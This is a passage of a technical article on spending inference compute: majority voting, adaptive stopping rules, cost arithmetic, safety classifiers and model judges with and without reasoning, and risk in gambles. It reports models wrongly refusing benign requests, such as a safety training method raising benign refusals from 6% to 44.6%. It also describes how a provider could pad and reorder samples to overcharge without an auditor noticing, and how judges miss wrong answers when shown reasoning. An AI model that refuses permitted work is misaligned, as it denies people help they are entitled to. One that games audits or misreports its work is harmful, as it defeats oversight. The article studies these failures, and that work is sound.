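Voting is faster than self-criticism when the votes run in parallel. At 100 tokens a second, the 2,627 tokens of Self-Refine in the earlier example take about 26 seconds, because each call needs the result of the one before. Five votes use about the same number of tokens but finish in about 5 seconds, plus any extra time the slowest chain takes. If a person's time costs $1 a minute, the difference is worth about 35 cents per decision, far more than the tokens cost.

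When a company runs models on its own hardware, parallel chains compete for the same capacity, so total work is the better measure. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3-30B on coding tasks, with 50 attempts each and public tests to select among them. The reasoning version scored 1.3, 4.3 and 12.0 points higher on three benchmarks, but took 6.5 times as long and used 6.7 times as much energy.

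Prompt tokens also change the ranking, because best-of-N has to re-read all eight solutions. It read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for voting. Counting both kinds of token widened its largest loss in Mirzaei's study from 14.1 to 16.8 points. Sequential refinement also re-reads its own text. Six full steps in Sharma and Chopra's design would re-read up to 61,440 tokens, adding 18 cents to an output bill of 37 cents at Gemini 4 Neon's price of $3 per million prompt tokens.

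Mathematics questions are short, however, while a decision may rest on a long file. Suppose a patient's record takes 20,000 tokens. At Gemini 4 Neon's prices, one chain of 4,000 tokens costs 12 cents, half of it for reading the record. Eight separate calls of 500 tokens produce the same amount of output but cost 54 cents, because the record is read eight times. As Wang and colleagues point out, a service that samples several outputs from one prompt counts the input only once, and then the two options cost the same. Without that feature or a cached prompt, one long chain is cheaper, and voting is worthwhile only if it avoids errors that would cost more than the extra 42 cents.

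## Deciding how many samples each question needs

A fixed vote uses the same number of chains for every question. If a model gives the same answer 90% of the time, three chains are enough for the majority to match that answer at least 95% of the time, but a 60/40 split takes about 65 chains to reach the same reliability. Adaptive methods try to use fewer tokens by drawing few samples when the answers agree and more when they don't.

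### The 0.95 rule

Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known stopping rule, Adaptive-Consistency, in *Let's Sample Step by Step*. The software draws one chain at a time and counts the votes for the leading answer, *v*₁, and for the runner-up, *v*₂. It then estimates the probability that the model is more likely to produce the leading answer than the runner-up. If the estimate passes a threshold, which they set at 0.95, the software returns the leading answer. Otherwise it draws another chain, up to a cap.

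The estimate ignores every answer except the top two. Let *q* be the share of those two answers' votes that the leader would win in the long run. Before any sampling, the rule treats all values of *q* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After the votes are in, the probability that *q* is above one half is

$$P = \frac{\int_{1/2}^{1} q^{v_1}(1-q)^{v_2}\,dq}{\int_{0}^{1} q^{v_1}(1-q)^{v_2}\,dq}$$

When the first *n* samples all agree, this simplifies to 1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹. Three agreeing samples give 0.938, which is too low to stop, and four give 0.969, so sampling stops at four. With one dissenting vote, a five-to-one split gives 0.938 and a six-to-one split gives 0.965, so sampling stops at seven instead.

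| Votes for the runner-up | Votes the leader needs | Total samples | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.969 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 0.954 |
| 4 | 11 | 15 | 0.962 |

On a yes/no question where the model gives one answer 90% of the time, the stopping rule ends sampling within seven samples in 87% of runs and uses about 5.6 samples on average. With a 60/40 split, only 24% of runs stop that early.

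The 0.95 is an average over many questions, and the rule can do much worse on a single one. On the 60/40 question, the first four samples all show the more likely answer 13% of the time and all show the less likely one 2.6% of the time. So about one in six runs that stop at four return the less likely answer. A stricter rule, PPR-1v1, limits that risk to 5% on every question, but it needs eight agreeing samples instead of four, even with only two options.

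### How much the rule saves

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 reasoning and programming datasets with three models. On the reasoning tasks, they compared it with a fixed vote over 40 chains. For commonsense questions, the rule used 15.8 samples on average and scored 65.8%, while the fixed vote scored 66.0%. For mathematics, it used 13.8 samples and scored 73.1%, while the fixed vote scored 73.2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 10 samples on average and the weaker Vicuna-13B needed 21.7, presumably because Vicuna's answers varied more.

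Their main result is 3.3 times fewer samples, rising to 7.9 times fewer on one set of logical expressions. The 3.3 seems to be an average of ratios, since 40 divided by 13.8 is only 2.9. A user's bill depends on the average number of samples, which fell by about 65% in mathematics.

The saving also depends on the size of the fixed vote. On the 90/10 question, the rule saves 86% compared with a vote of 40 chains, and 46% compared with a vote of 10 when the rule is also capped at 10. Many users would never have run 40 chains, since Wang and colleagues advised starting with 5 or 10.

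### Sharing a budget among many questions

Someone with a batch of decisions and a fixed budget has to choose which question gets the next sample. Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a paper for a workshop at the NeurIPS conference, analysed this choice. If the two most likely answers have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that a vote over *x* samples misses the modal answer shrinks roughly as

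$$e^{-mx}, \qquad m = (\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2})^2$$

The margin *m* is 0.40 for a 90/10 split and 0.02 for a 60/40 split, so the 60/40 question needs about 20 times as many samples for the same reliability. A user with a limited budget should therefore take no extra samples on the closest questions, because below a certain margin each additional sample helps more on another question.

After each sample, Blend-ASC ranks all the questions by two confidence scores, one from the 0.95 rule and one from PPR-1v1, and gives the next sample to the question with the lowest combined rank. The 0.95 rule's score counts for more early on, and the PPR-1v1 score counts for more as the budget runs out. A question that has used over 16 times the average number of samples gets no more.

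Feng and colleagues tested six pairings of a model with a benchmark, storing 100 answers per question and simulating each method by drawing from them. At a temperature of 0.8, Blend-ASC matched a 64-chain vote with an average of 6.8 times fewer samples, and the 2023 rule, adapted to a fixed budget, used 5.9 times fewer. Blend-ASC's advantage fell to 3.7 times at a temperature of 0.6 and 3.1 at 1.0. These figures are also averages of ratios. Blend-ASC used about 12 samples per question at 0.8, so the total number of samples would fall by a factor of 5.3 rather than 6.8.

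All these figures cover only questions whose most common answer is correct. Feng and colleagues left out the rest to make the comparison fair, but a user can't remove them from a real workload. When they plotted plain voting on all questions in multiple-choice benchmarks, accuracy often did not rise steadily with the number of samples.

### The cost of waiting

Drawing samples one at a time is slower than drawing them in parallel. Suppose each chain has 500 tokens and the model writes 100 tokens a second. A ten-chain parallel vote takes 5 seconds. On the 90/10 question, the 0.95 rule with a cap of ten uses about 5.4 chains and takes 27 seconds. At $15 per million tokens, the rule saves 3.4 cents, but if someone is waiting and their time is worth $1 a minute, the extra 22 seconds cost 37 cents.

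Drawing chains in batches avoids most of the delay. If the software draws four chains at once and adds six more only when the four disagree, it uses about 6.1 chains and takes 6.7 seconds on average. This saves 3 cents, but the extra wait costs about 3 cents when a person is waiting, so the plan breaks even in that case and saves money otherwise.

*Seer Self-Consistency* (2025) offers another way to avoid sampling chains one after another. The model first gives several quick answers without long reasoning, and how much they disagree determines how many full chains to run in parallel. *PETS* (ICML 2026) also uses a warm-up stage to estimate how many samples each question needs.

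Another option is to start every chain and stop some partway. *Slim-SC* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) splits each chain into thoughts at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Every three seconds, it compares new thoughts with those in the other chains, and when two are nearly identical, it stops one of the chains. It begins stopping chains only after about a minute, because most chains open by restating the problem.

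The table gives their results on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, averaged over three runs. The batch rule draws chains in groups and stops when a whole group agrees. The pruning row shows the version that keeps the chain with more varied thoughts.

| | R1-Distill-14B accuracy | Tokens | Seconds | QwQ-32B accuracy | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 58.8% | 7,000 | 112 | 64.4% | 8,000 | 157 |
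| Full vote | 63.0% | 421,000 | 536 | 66.8% | 119,000 | 312 |
| Batch rule | 62.0% | 262,000 | 876 | 66.0% | 26,000 | 315 |
| Slim-SC | 62.5% | 278,000 | 296 | 64.6% | 95,000 | 250 |

With R1-Distill, Slim-SC cut the time by 45% and the tokens by 34% and lost half a point of accuracy. With QwQ, Slim-SC lost almost all of the vote's 2.4-point gain, while the batch rule kept two thirds of the gain with about a fifth of the tokens. At $0.50 per million tokens, each error avoided relative to one chain costs about 56 cents with the batch rule on QwQ and $2.30 with the full vote. Accuracy varied by one to four points between runs, so these costs are rough.

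Pruning similar chains to save tokens is risky because it removes votes for the same answer. Hong and colleagues justify it by showing that wrong chains resemble one another more than right ones do. Among the most similar pairs from R1-Distill on GPQA, 45% had two wrong chains and 30% had two right ones, so pruning removed more wrong votes. On a workload where the model is usually right, most of the pruned chains would probably be correct.

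### Judging the first chain

*Learning When to Sample* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids unnecessary votes by first deciding whether to accept the answer from one finished chain. After each sentence of that chain, the software records the model's probability for every answer option and the uncertainty of its wording. It also counts features of the text, including hedging words and overlap with the question. A small neural network uses this record to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. If the estimate is below a threshold, the software samples up to ten chains and votes, stopping early if they agree.

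Unlike the agreement and entropy gates that failed on GPQA, this network learned from chains labelled right or wrong, so it estimates correctness directly.

Xiong and colleagues trained a separate network for each of five open-weight models on medical examination questions, then tested it on 1,000 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. On average, the method used 71.7% fewer tokens than a full vote and 36.6% fewer than a vote that stopped early. Accuracy was 0.41 and 0.31 points lower, respectively, with a spread of 0.58 points in both cases, so there may be no real loss.

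If the loss is real, the saving isn't always worth it. A vote over ten 400-token chains costs 6 cents at $15 per million tokens, and cutting that by 71.7% saves 4.3 cents. Losing 0.41 points of accuracy means one more error in about 244 decisions, so the full vote is worth paying for once an error costs more than about $10.50. The method also needs access to the model's internal probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.

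*Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its method accepts a single answer when the model's confidence is high and otherwise collects votes weighted by confidence. With Gemma-3-4B on GSM8K, it used about 70% less computation than a plain vote.

### The modal answer can still be wrong

A stopping rule finds the most common answer with fewer samples, but it can't make that answer correct. Aggarwal and colleagues expect their method to fail wherever majority voting fails. Suppose a model gets a yes/no question right only 10% of the time. In 66% of runs, the first four samples all give the wrong answer, and the 0.95 rule stops there. The rule can't distinguish a confident mistake from an easy question, so both get the fewest samples.

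In *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the model's probability for every option at the end of each chain, which carries more information than the chosen option alone. They tested this method on 90 multiple-choice questions with the small model Qwen3-1.7B, artificially flattening the probabilities to make the modal answer harder to identify. In the hardest setting, their method needed 77 samples on average to identify the modal answer with 95% confidence, while PPR-1v1 needed 1,733. The extra samples did not improve accuracy, which was 72.2% with 77 samples and 70.7% with 1,733. In the easiest setting, about 25 samples gave 72.5% accuracy.

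The saving of up to 96% also depends on the flattening. Their theory shows that the probabilities add nothing when the model has settled on one option by the end of each chain, as the models in Bahuguna's study of GPQA nearly always had. Without flattening and with at most 128 samples, their method identified Qwen3-1.7B's modal answer in 90.8% of runs, against 88.7% for PPR-1v1. The gap was much wider for the weaker Llama-3.2-1B, at 56.6% against 36.1%.

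### When the provider decides when to stop

A provider that runs the vote and charges for each chain earns more by sampling more. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that publishing the stopping rule and showing the user every answer doesn't prevent overcharging. A dishonest provider can generate extra samples and reorder them so that each one appears necessary under the rule. It can also stop adding samples before the sequence looks suspicious to an auditor who uses the most powerful statistical test and accepts a 10% chance of accusing an honest provider.

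They simulated this with the 0.95 rule on three small models. The table gives the number of extra samples per question.

| | GSM8K, median | GSM8K, mean | AIME, median | AIME, mean | GPQA, median | GPQA, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 13.5 | 5 | 101.0 | 0 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 6.0 | 3 | 82.0 | 0 | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0 | 3.1 | 3 | 69.6 | 0 | 1.0 |

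Most questions get few or no extra samples, but a few get hundreds or thousands. A provider has the most room to add extra samples when the top two answers are nearly tied, which is also when an honest provider would need many samples. At 1,000 tokens per chain and $15 per million tokens, the average of 101 extra samples on AIME adds about $1.50 per question.

The study shows that such overcharging is possible and profitable, but gives no evidence that any provider does it. An auditor who combined evidence from many questions would be more likely to catch it, and for open-weight models, secure hardware or cryptographic proofs could confirm what the provider ran. Users can also run the stopping rule in their own software and request each chain separately. This prevents the provider from adding chains, but users still have to trust the provider's count of hidden reasoning tokens.

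### Setting the rule for a real workload

The user can reuse the labelled cases from the voting test to check whether adaptive sampling is worth setting up, if they stored each case's answers in order. Ten 400-token chains for each of 300 cases cost $18 at $15 per million tokens. The user can then replay the stored answers, with no further calls, to find the accuracy and average cost of a single sample, a fixed vote, the 0.95 rule and the four-then-six plan. The pilot should use the user's own cases because the best threshold can vary with the type of question. With one model, Xiong and colleagues' best threshold was 0.20 on mathematics questions and 0.80 on general knowledge, and they used 500 labelled cases to set each one.

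The pilot also shows how often unanimous answers are wrong. If many are, changing the stopping rule won't help, and the user needs a better model or prompt.

A cap of five to ten samples is reasonable for most decisions. If the answers are still split after ten samples, the question is probably close to a tie, and dozens more would only show which answer the model gives slightly more often. The money is usually better spent on sending the question to a stronger model, as in the cascades described earlier, or to a person.

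The next table compares these choices using invented accuracies. A small model at $0.50 per million output tokens writes four 400-token chains per case. The chains agree on 80% of cases, and their answer is right in 96% of those. In the other 20%, the majority vote is right 60% of the time. The large model uses 1,000 tokens at $40 per million and is right on 85% of the disputed cases.

| What happens after four samples | Accuracy | Cost per decision | Break-even price against the row above |
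|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the vote | 88.8% | 0.08 cents | |
| Draw six more samples for disputed cases | 89.6% | 0.10 cents | $0.03 |
| Send disputed cases to the large model | 93.8% | 0.88 cents | $0.18 |
| Skip the small model and use the large one for every case | 95.0% | 4.00 cents | $2.60 |

Drawing six more samples is cheap but corrects fewer than one decision in a hundred. Sending cases where the samples disagree to the large model corrects another four in a hundred, at about 18 cents per correction. This leaves the 3.2 errors per hundred on which all four samples agreed. The user can reduce those only by sending agreed cases to the large model too, which is worth doing for every case once an error costs more than $2.60.

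## Safety judgments where false alarms are costly

Accuracy counts every wrong answer equally, so it is a poor measure of a system that screens mostly harmless messages. If 1,000 messages in a million are harmful, a filter that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time. The same problem affects a checker for false statements in answers that are mostly true.

### False alarms in a million messages

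Two rates describe such a filter better than accuracy does:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless messages flagged}}{\text{all harmless messages}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{harmful messages flagged}}{\text{all harmful messages}}$$

On this stream, a filter with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages but also flags 99,900 harmless ones. A platform that blocks flagged messages would therefore block 111 harmless messages for every harmful one. Even a 1% false positive rate would produce 9,990 false alarms.

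Most classifiers produce both a verdict and a score, such as the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe". The user flags every message that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful messages through. To compare two methods fairly, evaluators therefore set each one's threshold so that both have the same false positive rate, often 1%, and then compare their recall.

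### Reasoning on and off

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, made this comparison on two tasks. In safety detection, the model judged whether a user's prompt or another model's response was unsafe. In hallucination detection, it judged whether the documents supplied with a question supported the answer.

Chegini and colleagues tested three groups of models. Five ordinary models from the Llama and Qwen families reasoned only when the prompt asked for it. Three others reasoned by default, and the researchers switched this off by inserting an empty reasoning block. The remaining three had further training for one of the tasks. For every model, the score was the probability of the verdict word, read either immediately or after the reasoning. The table gives some of the averages. The DeepSeek-R1 here is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the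 original DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Model | Task | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, direct | Recall at 1% false positives, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Safety | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Lynx-8B, fine-tuned | Hallucination | 71.9% | 83.0% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Safety | 80.5% | 81.8% | 36.1% | 24.1% |
| QwQ-32B, built-in reasoning | Safety | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
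| QwQ-32B, built-in reasoning | Hallucination | 81.4% | 85.8% | 51.8% | 39.2% |
| K2-Think, built-in reasoning | Hallucination | 83.1% | 85.7% | 54.4% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Safety | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, built-in reasoning | Safety | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |

Their full results cover 19 model-task pairs. Reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 of them and lowered average recall at a 1% false positive rate in all 19. Accuracy did not rise in the last two rows of the table or for the smallest Llama model on hallucinations.

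On the stream of a million messages, the fine-tuned safety classifier would catch 400 harmful messages without reasoning and 138 with it, for the same 9,990 false alarms. Reasoning is therefore not worth its extra tokens at this false-alarm rate, however serious the errors are. At its default threshold, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of unsafe text but also flagged 15.3% of safe text, which would mean about 153,000 false alarms.

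Reasoning does better when a user can tolerate more false alarms. With Lynx-8B, it was slightly worse than no reasoning at a 3% false positive rate and slightly better at 5%. But when harm is rare, loosening the threshold adds many false alarms for each extra harmful message caught. Moving the fine-tuned safety classifier from a 1% to a 5% false positive rate without reasoning catches 226 more harmful messages and adds 39,960 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 177 times as bad as a false alarm.

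### Why the mistakes look certain

Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushes a fine-tuned safety classifier's scores toward 0 or 1. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including when the classifier was wrong. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7. They also interrupted the reasoning after each token to read the score. For one harmless message, the classifier's probability that it was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. Averaged over all false alarms, the score rose steadily during the reasoning.

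Extreme scores reduce recall at a fixed false positive rate when harmless messages score as high as the most obviously harmful ones. Stretching all the scores toward the ends without changing their order would have no effect, because this recall depends only on the order. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmless messages, so that a 1% rate allows ten false alarms. If 30 harmless messages score 0.99, the threshold has to go above 0.99, and the classifier misses every harmful message that scores 0.99 or less. On XSTest, an extreme case among the nine safety test sets, the fine-tuned classifier with reasoning caught 97.4% of unsafe responses at the default threshold and none at a 1% false positive rate.

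At a 1% false positive rate, asking QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked worse than using the token probability under the same prompt. Stated confidence gave a recall of 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, compared with 30.6% and 16.8% for the token probability. On several test sets, its recall was zero. Chegini and colleagues suggest that the stated scores are too coarse, since many messages share the same number and a threshold can't separate them.

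### Combining the two scores

Reasoning helped on some test sets, though the averages don't show it. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, the model's false positive rate there was already only 2.4% at the default threshold.

Chegini and colleagues therefore averaged the direct and reasoned scores with equal weight. On CovidQA this raised recall to 79.2%, higher than either score alone, and across the hallucination tests the average roughly matched or beat the better of the two. Averaging was less reliable on safety. Among the five ordinary models, the combined score had higher recall than the direct score for three and lower recall for two, including Qwen2.5-32B, where the combined score reached 33.0% and the direct score 36.1%.

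Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, but direct answers still did better.

### Smaller and faster classifiers

Chegini and colleagues compared modes within a model that had learned from written reasoning. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, instead trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model twice on the same 127,465 moderation examples, once with written reasoning before each verdict and once with the verdict alone. The version trained with reasoning scored 81.35 on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and the verdict-only version scored 81.42.

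A 395-million-parameter classifier that generates no text scored 82.90. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 44.8% of harmful cases, while a reasoning classifier trained on the same data caught 10.1%. These two classifiers differ in architecture as well as reasoning, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about reasoning than comparing the two Llama versions.

Na suggests that the usual moderation tests may be too easy for reasoning to help, and expects it to help when a policy has several conditions to check. *AdaGuard* (2026), which tests a classifier on policies written by users, gives some support for this. Late in training, reasoning corrected about 23% of one model's verdicts and changed about 17% from right to wrong. A version that chose when to reason used 669 output tokens on average instead of 1,069.

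Direct classifiers are also faster. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that a classifier with written reasoning used about 238 tokens and 10 seconds per verdict, while one that gave only a label took 68 milliseconds and was more accurate on responses. At $0.50 per million tokens, reasoning about a million messages would cost $119. A user who wants the combined score could cut this to about $6 by reasoning only about the 50,000 or so messages that a direct classifier flags at a loose threshold. Chegini and colleagues did not test this, but one of their results suggests it could work. Without reasoning, the ordinary Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe examples. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them and wrongly flagged only 63 others.

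*RealGuard* (2026) replaces the written reasoning with a few hidden computation steps. Its largest version raised F1 on user requests from 81.0 to 82.8 and cut the delay from 792 to 57 milliseconds. F1 reflects a single threshold, so this gain doesn't show what the recall would be at a strict false positive rate.

### The vote share as a score

Majority voting can also produce a score, which is the share of *N* sampled verdicts that are "unsafe". This score can take only *N* + 1 values, so with ten votes the user can set the threshold only between eleven levels.

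The next table shows two invented cases with ten votes. In the first, errors are independent, and each vote has a 20% chance of being "unsafe" if the message is harmless and a 70% chance if it is harmful. In the second, the model votes "unsafe" 99% of the time on 3% of harmless messages and 1% of the time on the rest.

| Rule for flagging | Independent errors: false positive rate | Independent errors: recall | Shared errors: false positive rate |
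|---|---|---|---|
| One sample says "unsafe" | 20% | 70% | 3.9% |
| At least 4 of 10 | 12.1% | 98.9% | 3.0% |
| At least 5 of 10 | 3.3% | 95.3% | 3.0% |
| At least 6 of 10 | 0.6% | 85.0% | 3.0% |
| All 10 | under 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

If errors are independent, voting helps a lot, although a user who wants a 1% false positive rate has to choose between 3.3% and 0.6%. If errors are shared, the rate stays near 3% whatever the voting rule, and more votes would not help. The user could then reach 1% only by discarding two thirds of the flags at random, which would also cut recall by two thirds.

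The evidence on trained classifiers looks more like the second case. When Na sampled the reasoning repeatedly and took the majority vote, the verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Most vote shares must therefore be at or near 0 or 1, where a threshold can't separate them. Ten chains of 238 tokens would also raise the cost of a million messages from $119 to $1,190.

For direct answers, a vote share only estimates a number the model has already calculated. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.31, about 310 of 1,000 samples at temperature 1 will be "unsafe" verdicts. Reading the probability gives a finer score from one pass. Voting makes sense mainly with commercial models whose probabilities users can't see.

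### Models as judges of other models' answers

Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers, either marking an answer right or wrong or picking the better of two. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as judges on three sets of paired answers, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning helped most with mathematics and code, where the judge has to check steps. It helped little on safety and knowledge and sometimes lowered accuracy, in some cases because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

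*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) is more favorable to reasoning. On RewardBench, one of the same benchmarks, small Qwen3 judges were about 10 points more accurate with reasoning and used less than twice the computation. The overhead was probably low because a judge has to read both answers either way. But the 10-point gain is an average over different kinds of question, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a judge of safety alone would gain less.

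Voting modestly improves model judges, but adding more votes soon stops helping. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority of three runs agreed with human ratings more often than a single run did, while step-by-step prompting did not help. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) reports that three votes raised a judge's correlation with human scores from 0.854 to 0.863, and that five votes did worse than three overall.

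Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common one for that pair. It took 11 votes to match the 50-vote verdict 95% of the time. These figures measure only how stable the verdicts are. Yagubyan also chose closely matched answers, which the models scored above 9 out of 10 on average, so many of the comparisons were near ties. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, which repeating one prompt can't reveal.

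Panels of different models also share errors, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) indicates. *CLEV* (2025) uses fewer calls than a full panel of three by calling the third judge only when the first two disagree. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the first two disagreed about 20% of the time, so the method averaged about 2.2 calls per answer instead of 3. Its F1 score was 92.7, against 93.5 for the full panel.

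A language-model judge can miss many more wrong answers when it also sees the reasoning behind them. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Qwen3-8B passed 63.8% of answers when it saw them alone and 93.6% when it also saw the reasoning. The published error rates imply that about 64% of the answers were wrong. By that estimate, the judge caught about 43% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 9% with it. Its false alarms on correct answers also fell, from about 24% to 1%, so a user who looked only at false alarms would think the judge had improved.

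### Refusing or complying

A chat model makes a safety decision whenever it refuses or complies with a request. Refusing a benign request is a false alarm, and complying with a harmful one is a miss. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether built-in reasoning improves this decision in four open-weight models. They used 2,500 harmful requests from difficult benchmarks and 2,885 benign ones. They had each model answer every request 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without, then compared the majority outcomes.

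Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same outcome with and without reasoning, and no model improved on both harmful and benign requests. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more when they reasoned, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. Reasoning had much the same effect as moving a threshold, because it reduced one kind of error but increased the other, without better separating harmful requests from benign ones.

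The model seems to largely settle on refusing or complying before it starts reasoning. A simple classifier predicted which it would do from the model's internal state at the first reasoning token, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing gives 50%. Ri and colleagues also cut chains off after their first 20% and sampled eight final responses from each. Disagreement among the eight was below 0.2 on a scale where 0 means all agree, a 95/5 split gives 0.19, and coin flips would average 0.875. Any differences between votes would therefore have to come from how the chains begin.

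Attempts to make models reason more about safety mostly shifted the balance between complying with harmful requests and refusing benign ones. The training method ThinkSafe cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusals of benign requests from 6.0% to 44.6%. Prompting had less effect. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), putting "Let's think step by step" before each request produced small, mixed changes in false refusals across four model families.

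The effect can also change with model size. *SafeRBench* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and found that the smallest and largest models were riskier with reasoning on, while the mid-sized ones were safer.

Larger commercial models make far fewer of these errors, but reasoning doesn't reliably reduce them either. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a LessWrong commentary, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.13% for Claude Opus 4.1, and extended reasoning raised the rate. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports separate results for harmful and benign requests, each with standard and extended reasoning. A team choosing an effort level needs the same four figures from its own traffic.

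## Choices under uncertainty, in games and in bargaining

Most of the experiments so far compare a model's verdict with an answer key, but many decisions have none. An investor can make a sensible bet and lose, and nobody can judge an opening price of $9 until the supplier replies. Researchers score such choices by their consequences, such as the money won over many rounds.

"Efficiency" has two meanings here. Token efficiency is the value a user gets for each token spent. Economic efficiency, in games and negotiations, is the share of the available joint gain that the players realise. If a machine costs a seller $3,000 to make and is worth $5,000 to a buyer, a sale creates a joint gain of $2,000. If the two haggle for so long that their combined gain falls to $1,800, they reach 90% economic efficiency, however they split the money. Extra reasoning could raise economic efficiency and still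 be a waste for the user who paid for it, because the other side might take the whole improvement.

### What "more rational" means in a gamble

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, had 20 models and 360 people choose between pairs of gambles. A typical option was a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing. They started from three pairs and varied the order of the options, the framing as gains or losses, and whether the prompt asked for an explanation. They ran each model ten times on each version at temperature 1 to measure how often it chose each option.

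They compared those frequencies with a benchmark player who always takes the option with the higher average payoff. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with the benchmark at 0.86 to 1. The conversational models, which included GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, correlated with it at less than 0.5. People's choices correlated with it at 0.14, probably because the gambles were ones on which people tend to depart from the benchmark. Meincke and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Flash as a reasoning model, so which group a model falls into may depend on its settings as well as its training.

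"More rational" therefore means closer to a player who cares only about averages. That standard suits a company making thousands of small bets, but it is a poor one for a family. Suppose a $300,000 house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. The average loss is $300, so this player would turn down full insurance at $400. Most homeowners would reasonably buy it.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which players saw ten boxes in two colours, guessed which colour hid a coin, and chose how much of their total to stake. People staked about a quarter when the split was six boxes to four, and more as the odds improved. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, staked around 90% whatever the odds and earned the highest scores.

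Whether it is wise to maximize the average result depends on what the player stands to lose. Suppose an investor starts with $1,000 and stakes 90% of her money on an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, ten times in a row. Her average result is high because a few lucky runs make a fortune. But with the most likely outcome, six wins and four losses, she ends with $1,000 × 1.9⁶ × 0.1⁴, or about $4.70. Staking a quarter of her money each time would have left her with about $1,207. A user who delegates such choices to a reasoning model needs to state their attitude to risk in the prompt, since the model may otherwise consider only the average result.

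Consistency is a less disputable advantage. In the study by Ge and colleagues, the reasoning models chose almost the same way when the two options swapped places or when a gain became the matching loss, while the conversational models often changed their choice. This matters for tasks such as purchasing, where the decision shouldn't depend on which supplier is listed first.

This advantage seems to come from training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while the version trained on mathematics behaved like a reasoning model, and two other families of open models showed the same split. Prompting had a smaller and odder effect. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models towards the benchmark, but asking for a mathematical one often moved them back. The researchers did not separate explanations written before the choice from those written after it. An explanation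 written afterwards can't have influenced the choice, so the prompting results are weak evidence about chain-of-thought.

They also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes, so the model had to estimate the odds itself. All the leading models then moved away from the benchmark, with GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moving only a little and the conversational models moving a lot. Many smaller open reasoning models also moved a long way, so training a model to reason did not reliably make it good at using a list of past outcomes.

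### Learning which option pays

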